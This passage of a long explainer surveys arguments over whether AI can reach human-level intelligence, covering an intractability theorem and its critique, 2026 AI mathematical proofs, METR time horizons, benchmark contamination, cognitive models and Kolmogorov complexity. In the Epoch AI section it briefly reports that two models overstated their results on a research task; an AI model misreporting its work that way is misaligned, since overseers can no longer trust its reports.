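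This means the proof does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. It could not then be used to solve that problem, so its existence would not contradict the theorem. If D can be any such distribution, the theorem holds, but it is about learning in general, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions can be computed quickly but not learned efficiently from examples. The theorem would be important if D were human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that version.

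Hirahara's examples are also very unlike human behaviour. He constructed them with techniques similar to encryption, which hide the pattern from any program that is too short. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a lot of visible structure. The recorded human chess moves in Guerzhoy's example have to follow the rules of chess, so a learner can rule out most conceivable distributions in advance.

He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no fact about D except that a computer can sample it efficiently, so every step would still hold if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the right label for an ImageNet photograph". It would then follow that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

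Guerzhoy calls it a remote possibility that the engineers solved an intractable problem by luck, and offers an even simpler task, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This task is certainly tractable, yet the same argument would "prove" that it is not.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. For example, suppose that every condition for your party's guest list mentions only two people, such as "Ann comes or Bob comes". If you leave Ann out, you have to invite Bob, which may force you to drop Carol, and so on. If these consequences contradict each other, you start again with Ann on the list, and if that fails too, no guest list will work. If they run out without a contradiction, you keep those choices and move on to the remaining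 guests. A computer can do this for thousands of names in moments.

To show that human behaviour is hard to learn from data, someone would have to use facts about human behaviour, and the Ingenia theorem uses none.

NP-hardness cannot apply to a single case, because it describes how difficulty grows over an infinite family of cases. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists. A method that ignored the examples and printed that program would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour immediately. Nobody knows which program to print, but that is what Papert called a theory barrier, a gap in what researchers know, and such gaps sometimes close.

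### What a learner brings to the data

A learner's success depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Infinitely many patterns fit any set of examples, so a learner without preferences could not predict anything new. According to the related "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than any other if every conceivable problem counts equally, though one method can be far better than another on a particular problem.

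Parity rules show how much this matters. There are about 10³⁰ possible parity rules for strings of 100 digits, but a program that assumes the labels follow one of them can usually find it from little more than 100 examples, with about a million steps of arithmetic. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a proof that methods that learn by gradual adjustment, as neural networks do, cannot solve the general problem in a reasonable time. On random strings, a rule that is wrong about one position predicts the labels no better than a rule that is wrong about all of them, so small adjustments give no sign of getting closer.

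Solving parity equations is useless for photographs, but convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, do very well with them. These networks apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so a detector that learns to find edges in one corner can also find them in the others. Guerzhoy notes that researchers credit much of the networks' success to how well this design suits natural images.

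For human behaviour, the question is whether anyone can find a learner with a suitable bias. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find one, but nobody has proved that we can't. Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists, since they learn within a few years to talk and act like the people around them. But they also ask questions, try things out and get corrected, so they have more to learn from than Dr. Ingenia, who has only a list of examples. Even if children have a good bias, engineers may not discover it or an equally good one.

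### Can anyone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, because proving a theorem about a distribution requires describing it mathematically. One shortcut would be to show that human behaviour is varied enough to be almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says such a result would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not provide it. He thinks they consider it important that D must be efficient to sample. This condition excludes some distributions but still allows sources that produce strings no person would ever write.

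Another approach would be to look for some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic hash function. Such a function scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the result. Someone who saw only the messages and the scrambled results could not feasibly learn the rule.

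Guerzhoy doubts that this would rescue the theorem. People can't run such algorithms in their heads and would need pen and paper. The rule may be much easier to learn if the examples include this written working, and the task may no longer be interesting if they don't. For instance, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key. The algorithm's code might also be in the machine's training data, in which case the machine would not have to work out the rule from results.

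In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that has produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe the unlikely event happened.

This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce a mind. It is less effective against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, and it took hundreds of millions of years.

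### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026. They warned psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, as theories of the mind or as substitutes for people in experiments. They wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning produced artificial general intelligence.

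Their wording became a little more cautious, though. In a draft, they said that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably. In the published version, they said that the systems cannot realistically do so reliably across all domains. They also allowed, in a footnote to the draft, that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". On this reading, the theorem is compatible with AI systems reproducing a great deal of human-like behaviour, one task at a time. But in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a press release about the article, van Rooij said that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

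Van Rooij and Guest cite the 2024 theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the same journal as the theorem, so the objection stands. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that, if the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is true, no fast method can learn a program within a given size from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but they have not proved that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which such methods fail.

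Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. He expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will demonstrate it before anyone can formally prove it is possible.

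## How close do current AI systems come to human intelligence?

No one has proved whether machines can match human intelligence, so the best evidence is what they do. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they do poorly at some ordinary office work. They also often reach their answers in ways quite unlike a person's, so how close they come to human intelligence depends on whether one compares performance, behaviour or mechanism.

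### Proofs of famous problems

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had proposed that if you mark n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, though human mathematicians improved on its result substantially within weeks. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, a Google DeepMind system settled nine more of Erdős's problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

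On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which was posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found "a completely new bizarre code" central to the argument and called the construction "some alien craziness". According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

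For comparison, Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on related questions when he heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof, according to Huxiu's *MIT团队赶在OpenAI公布前发布唯一博弈猜想相关95页证明* (2026). Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the AI's manuscripts because of sign errors and patched 14 others.

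The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves exactly the statement experts had vetted, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

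Alpöge contributed a great deal himself. He guided Claude through months of work, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to the one that worked, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together, and weaker evidence than the October results of what a machine can do alone.

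On precisely stated problems in mathematics, current systems now outperform almost everyone, though their famous successes overstate their ability a little because they come from a larger number of attempts. The systems are also much worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she asked another OpenAI model what some of the paper's main claims were. Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Human experts have, however, made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

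### How long a job can an agent finish?

The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, mostly in software. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs, which it either records or estimates. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success falls to one half. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The model may take much less time, and it can still fail at shorter tasks.

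*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. However, METR had few tasks long enough to separate the strongest models, so the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

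The human task times are uncertain too. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an error as large as the typical difference between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a range of about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time of the horizons is more robust, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

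The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

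### Where the machines fall short

In November, METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

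Results on ordinary work were similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office and that none met its standard for employees. The two models in the title lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how well the company's agents did on tasks from its own researchers. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. On METR's tasks, an older model from another company had already achieved a 50 per cent success rate at around 12 hours. The two sets of tasks are different,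 so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, the gap suggests that success on self-contained tasks overstates how well agents do the jobs that come up in a real laboratory.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already seen the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

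Systems that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture cannot design a useful test, partly because of how they learn. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder when only an experienced colleague can tell good work from bad. Epoch's invention task complicates this explanation, because anyone can measure how much a training method helps. But each measurement takes an expensive experiment, whereas checking a step in a proof costs almost nothing, so the cost of feedback may matter as much as its clarity.

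If that is right, the gaps are weak evidence that the missing abilities are too complex for current machines. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, since people find it much easier to judge whether a test is useful than to prove a conjecture that had gone unproved for 24 years.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a solver copes with something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the original set within the test's cost limit, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, while the AI systems of the time scored below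 10 per cent. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on it.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, replaced the grids with small video games in ARC-AGI-3. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent at launch. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose rapidly, so these low scores may not last. Still, the results showed that AI systems could master one kind of unfamiliar puzzle and fail almost completely at another that people could manage.

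### Do the tests measure ability?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are misleading in any case. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used to compare models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. The audit also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that they had been trained on them.

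Leaked solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject working code lower it. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that the model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole set. The audit therefore shows that a score near the top of SWE-bench Verified means little, but not that models are worse at programming than their scores suggested.

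A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, includes problems from private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new problems are also longer and harder, so leaks account for only part of the difference. They cite evidence that some commercial models could guess a hidden wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do without having seen the question. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect leaks.

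Companies can also tune a model to a test without leaking anything. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company enters 20 equally good versions, and luck alone gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

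Landgrebe and Smith caution that bad benchmarks do not vindicate their claim that AGI is impossible, because a test that cannot establish an ability does not show that the ability is missing. They also note that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent leaks.

The worst of these problems do not apply to the new theorems. Nobody had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so no proof of it can have been in the training data. Minzer's preprint did not provide one either, since it proved something weaker, and he had rushed it out in response to a rumour that OpenAI already had the stronger result. A confident style or familiar layout might sway a human or AI judge, but it has no effect on the Lean checkers.

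But the reply rules out only copied answers, and the ingredients of a proof can still come from the training data. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on the literature, so this doesn't make the achievement less real. However, the proof tests how well a system can combine and extend what people have written, and doesn't show how well it would do in a field with no existing literature.

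The reply also does not carry over to other kinds of work, because in mathematics the rules never change and a proof is either valid or not. Landgrebe and Smith mainly doubt that machines can cope with surroundings that keep changing, and proving theorems cannot settle that doubt. The Epoch and METR results are more directly relevant to it, and they are much less favorable to current AI systems.

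### Do the systems behave like people?

GPT-4.5's success in Turing's test is some evidence that it behaves like a human, but only in casual conversation. Psychology experiments allow a more exact comparison because they record what thousands of people did in the same situation.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata, Bethge and colleagues used such records to build a model called Centaur. They started from a language model with 70 billion weights, a smaller version of the LLaMa-3.1 model that passed Turing's test. They wrote out in plain English 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning from rewards and other topics, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then added weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number and trained these to predict each choice from the instructions and what that person had done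 so far.

They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice that the person really made:

| Model | Average negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' own models | 0.56 | 57% |
| The language model before the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

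The last column is e raised to minus the score, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in every experiment but one, even though each of those models was designed for a particular kind of task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, added a third option to a task that had offered two, or used logical reasoning problems unlike those in its training.

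Even before training on any of this data, the language model predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialised models did. It had evidently learned a good deal about how people choose from its general training on text. The extra training changed the probabilities modestly, but such differences add up over a long series of choices.

Critics then tested whether Centaur really resembles people. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits. Bowers and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur could recall as many as 256, and that they could get it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which is impossible for a human nervous system. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order always to give a particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept predicting the original participants'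 choices, so it must have been relying partly on patterns in the earlier choices instead of on the instructions.

Centaur therefore matches human behaviour well within experiments like those it learned from, but can go badly wrong just outside them. Even this is more than critics of AI might have expected. The failures are better evidence of this model's limits than of the limits of what is possible, because its makers trained it to predict choices and did not give it a human memory or human reflexes.

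### Do they work the way a mind works?

To test whether language models process language as the brain does, neuroscientists give people and models the same sentences. They record people's brain activity in a scanner, fit a formula that predicts it from the numbers inside the model, and test the formula on sentences left out of the fitting. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 43 models. The best ones predicted nearly all of the variation in brain activity that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

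Some of the evidence that brains and language models process language alike can be explained by the timing of the brain recordings. Brain activity changes slowly, so two recordings made close together look similar whatever the person is reading. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that earlier studies had often used some recordings for fitting and neighbouring ones for testing. With the data split that way, a formula that used only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

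Language models do not keep becoming more like the brain as they improve. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2025) followed models through training and found that their fit to the brain's language areas rose with their grasp of grammar, but was less closely tied to later gains in reasoning and knowledge of the world. Once models predicted words better than people, further improvement no longer increased this fit.

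Researchers can also look inside a model and trace how it gets an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Its performance was right and its explanation was human, but the explanation did not describe the process inside it. (People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong as well.)

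### A hundred thousand childhoods of words

Language models also learn from far more language than children do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text. LLaMa-3.1-405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token, which is about 110,000 times as many.

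Children have other advantages that may explain part of the gap, including an evolved brain and the chance to see and touch what people are talking about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one toddler's head. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So a modest sample of one child's experience is enough to learn some words, though children go on to do much more with words than match them to pictures.

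Language models can learn some things without trillions of words of training text. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain responses to sentences almost as well as models with far more training. Grammar may thus take fairly little data to learn, while broad knowledge and the ability to reason in many fields take most of the data.

The gap is good evidence that current systems learn differently from children, and so that they don't match human intelligence in mechanism. It is much weaker evidence against a match in performance, since a doctor who took three times as long as her classmates to qualify may still be excellent. But a system that needs an enormous number of examples will be at a disadvantage where data are scarce, such as in a new job that little has been written about.

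### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems already have human-level general intelligence. By this they mean sufficiently broad and deep ability across many fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They argue that we judge people to be generally intelligent by what they can do, and that current models have done enough to be judged generally intelligent too. No person is good at everything, and in their view a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, know everything, resemble a human or outperform the best human experts.

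Chen and colleagues published this in February, before the year's famous proofs, which have strengthened the case for depth. The case for breadth is more open to dispute. Epoch's models did not meet the standard for an ordinary employee, which is a fairer comparison here than a person who is good at everything. Chen and colleagues could reply that no one would deny a brilliant mathematician was intelligent because he was a poor office worker.

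*The Relativity of AGI* suggests why the two sides struggle to agree. It defines generality as a system's average performance over a stated mix of tasks, within a stated budget of time and computing power. A system that succeeds at 99 per cent of well-defined problems and 20 per cent of tasks that need judgement would succeed 91 per cent of the time if nine in ten tasks were well defined, but only 28 per cent of the time if nine in ten needed judgement. Two people may therefore agree about every test result but disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent, because they have different mixes in mind. People's performance also depends on the mix, and most people would do very badly on one made up of open problems in number theory.

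Melanie Mitchell doubts that the test results mean what they seem to. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" with mechanisms unlike ours, and proposes studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who also cannot explain what they are thinking. The article mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist showed that Hans was watching for small, unconscious movements by his questioners, so he could not answer correctly when they did not know the answer.

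An open mathematical problem passes that check automatically, because nobody knows the answer. Mitchell's doubts are therefore weakest for the greatest recent achievements. They are stronger when someone infers a wider ability from a test score, such as being a good lawyer from a high mark on a law exam. A person who passes the exam usually has many other skills that a lawyer needs, because those skills tend to go together in people, but they may not in a machine that works differently.

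The mathematician Chris Danforth says in UVM Magazine's *How Smart is AI?* that AI "doesn't know anything", and that he does not think it can be smart, because it cannot feel. This makes feeling a condition of intelligence, so no improvement in what machines can do would count against his view.

The computer scientist Peter Denning bases his case in *Turing's Mistake* (2026) on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. He argues that this knowledge will therefore be missing from the text that machines learn from. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example, and knowing when a colleague is about to lose patience might be another.

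Tacit knowledge can still leave traces in text. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Language models follow it too, because the pattern appears in what people write. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that people can't explain, if the skill leaves enough evidence to learn from. Denning's argument is stronger for skills that leave little trace in any record, such as judging how firmly to hold a ripe peach. It fits GPT-6-Astra's trouble with soft materials, and perhaps also models' failure to design a test that METR's researchers wanted to use, since the researchers may not have been able to say in advance what would make one useful. But a robot can gather its own evidence by picking up many peaches, as a person does.

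## Do we know enough to say how complex intelligence is?

A robot that crushes a peach may have had too little practice or a badly designed hand. A critic who instead blames the complexity of intelligence has to know something about that complexity. Chandrasekaran and Reeker (1974), two computer scientists at Ohio State University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence – A Case for Agnosticism* that nobody knew enough. They called their own position Agnostic and wrote that almost everyone who had published on the limits of machines was either a True Believer, who thought that thinking machines were "just around the corner", or an Infidel, who thought they were impossible.

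Chandrasekaran and Reeker's agnostic was willing to accept that the mind is a machine, but did not know whether anyone could design another one like it. True Believers assumed that a human being cannot be too complex to design in practice, which sets an upper bound on human complexity. Chandrasekaran and Reeker added that people could agree on how complex the mind is and still not know how hard it would be to work out its structure. They did say that the mind is "not a simple machine". In a 1972 version of the paper, they admitted that they had few compelling arguments of their own and relied on the weakness of the other two positions, though an agnostic today has better arguments.

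### What is there to measure?

Intelligence has no universally accepted definition, as Abela (2025) notes in *From Dennett to Transformers*, and people who disagree about what it is will also disagree about what to measure. Even "human-level" and "general" intelligence can differ. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes an imaginary company whose new AI fails both of the tasks you give it. The company replies that its AI is human-level, and that most people could not do those tasks either. Rapaport (2026) describes a similar disagreement over Turing's test. Some people think language models have passed it and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed it without being intelligent, and others think they have not passed it.

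Until recently, humans were the only clear example of intelligence. Their example shows that a human amount of complexity is enough for intelligence, but not how much is necessary. Similarly, someone who had seen only a grandfather clock could not tell whether clocks need pendulums until they saw a sundial. AI systems could be a second example, but whether they count depends on a definition of intelligence, which we do not have.

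A more radical doubt is whether complexity belongs to the thing being measured. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity depends on how one interprets a system, and that without an interpreter all behaviours are equally complex. This is partly right, since anyone could invent a programming language in which a single symbol prints *War and Peace*. But Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom description length is also named, addressed this problem in 1965. In a passage quoted in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), he expected estimates in different "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*, and it matters even less for a brain. However, estimating description length requires an agreed text, such as that of *War and Peace*, and nobody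 has one for intelligence.

### Counting what a person knows

The philosopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, tried to estimate how big the mind's program is by adding up what a person knows and can do:

| Part of the mind | Items |
|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Patterns recognised by sight | 200,000 |
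| Patterns recognised by other senses | 200,000 |
| Movements | 200,000 |

He estimated the number of memories by supposing that a person learns something new every minute for 70 years, except during the third of that time spent in dreamless sleep, and forgets nine-tenths of it. That leaves about 3 million items. He then checked whether the brain had room for as many as 10 million. If a fifth of the synapses in the cortex store one bit each, there are about a million bits for each item, or 60 typed pages.

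Cherniak presented this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and concluded only that his total was "not entirely unrealistic". Ten million items of a million bits each come to 10 trillion bits, about 10,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people retain over a lifetime. Cherniak's figure measures storage space and Landauer's measures what people remembered in experiments, but the gap still shows how much an estimate depends on the method.

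Cherniak expected the mind's program to be a huge, inelegant patchwork of interdependent parts, and he argued that nobody could reasonably establish that such a program was the right one. If he was right, it may be impossible to confirm that a machine's mechanism fully matches ours. It is easier to confirm that a machine matches our performance, because we can check whether a program translates well without knowing whether it translates as people do.

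Abela suggests that human intelligence may have an exceptionally long description, since the brain has 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses. He adds that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so it would not have evolved to such a size and complexity without a large benefit. But a brain made of many copies of one useful circuit would use a lot of energy and still have a short description. Abela presents his suggestion as a hypothesis and does not derive a lower bound on the description's length.

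### Why nobody can calculate a description length

Even if everyone agreed on a definition and someone wrote down a complete record of an intelligent system as a string of binary digits, no general method could calculate the string's description length.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who came up with the idea of description length independently of Kolmogorov, ran into a small version of the problem as a student. In the early 1960s he took a programming course at Columbia University where the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. Chaitin (1974) recalls in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* that they often found a program they could not improve on, but could not even begin to prove that it was the shortest, for example that no program for listing the prime numbers had fewer than 28 instructions.

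We can't reliably find the shortest program that prints the string by running every possible program in order of length, because no general method can tell whether a program that has been running for a thousand years will eventually print the string or never stop. This is an instance of the halting problem.

The search still produces upper bounds. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes a procedure that finds the shortest program that prints the string within a fixed number of steps. As the number of steps increases, this program's length can only stay the same or fall, and it eventually reaches the true description length, but nobody can tell in general when it has.

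Shen also gives a proof that no cleverer method exists. With some made-up numbers, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program of 50,000 bits could calculate the description length of any string.
2. Use it to write a second program, which goes through all strings in order until it finds one with a description length of more than a million bits, and prints that string. Such a string exists, because there are not enough short programs to print every string.
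3. The second program contains the first, plus the number 1,000,000 and a few instructions. It might be 51,000 bits long.
4. So a program of 51,000 bits prints a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

If the first program were longer, a number larger than a million would produce the same contradiction.

### Chaitin's theorem

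Chaitin showed that mathematicians cannot get far by proving lower bounds on description length case by case, which would otherwise largely make up for the lack of a program that calculates it. His theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof, as programs like Lean do. For every such system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its description length is more than L.

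The proof is much like the last one:

1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length and checks each one.
2. Make it stop at the first proof that some particular string has a description length of more than L, and print that string.
3. Let U be the length of the part that generates and checks proofs. Writing down the number L takes about log₂ L bits, and the remaining instructions take a constant c. The program is therefore U + log₂ L + c bits long.
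4. Choose L large enough that

U + log₂ L + c < L

5. If the system contained such a proof, this program would find it and print the string. But the program is shorter than L bits, and the proof established that no program that short can print the string. So the system contains no such proof.

L does not have to be much larger than U. If U is 30,000 bits, L can be 31,000, because writing 31,000 in binary takes only 15 bits. In *Surprises in Logic*, Baez (2016) asked a programmer to guess how long the proof checker for ordinary arithmetic would have to be, and the programmer guessed a few thousand bytes. Shen roughly estimates that L is at most 100,000 bits, or 12,500 bytes, for most natural choices of language and axioms.

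A program of a few kilobytes can produce very elaborate things. Baez mentions a 2009 animated film of an alien landscape generated by a program of less than 4 kilobytes, though it relies on a PC's operating system and graphics software. He says he would like to see a program of a few kilobytes that shows the big bang, the evolution of life and finally someone writing that same program. He cannot prove that such a program exists, and nobody can disprove it.

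The theorem also applies to tasks. Suppose someone proved that every program able to do a certain task is at least a billion bits long. Any particular program that provably did the task would then have a description length of nearly a billion bits, because otherwise a much shorter program could print it and run it. The theorem rules out a proof of that. The human genome holds 6 billion bits and the weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 6.5 trillion, so nobody will prove in this way that intelligence needs more than either. Anyone can establish an upper bound, however, by producing a program that works.

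### What the theorem leaves open

We can have strong evidence for a claim we cannot prove, so a lack of proof alone is no reason to be agnostic. Shen gives the example of tossing a coin a million times and writing down the results. We cannot prove in ordinary mathematics that this string has a description length of more than 100,000 bits. It almost certainly does, though, because so few strings have a shorter description that the chance of tossing one is about 1 in 2^900,000.

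Arbital's *Most complex things are not very compressible* uses this kind of counting to answer people who, whenever something looks complicated, ask how anyone can be sure it isn't simple. If a compression program reduces a text file from 10 kilobytes to 2, further effort won't reduce it to one byte. A byte has only 256 possible values, so it can represent at most 256 files, and this file is almost certainly not one of them.

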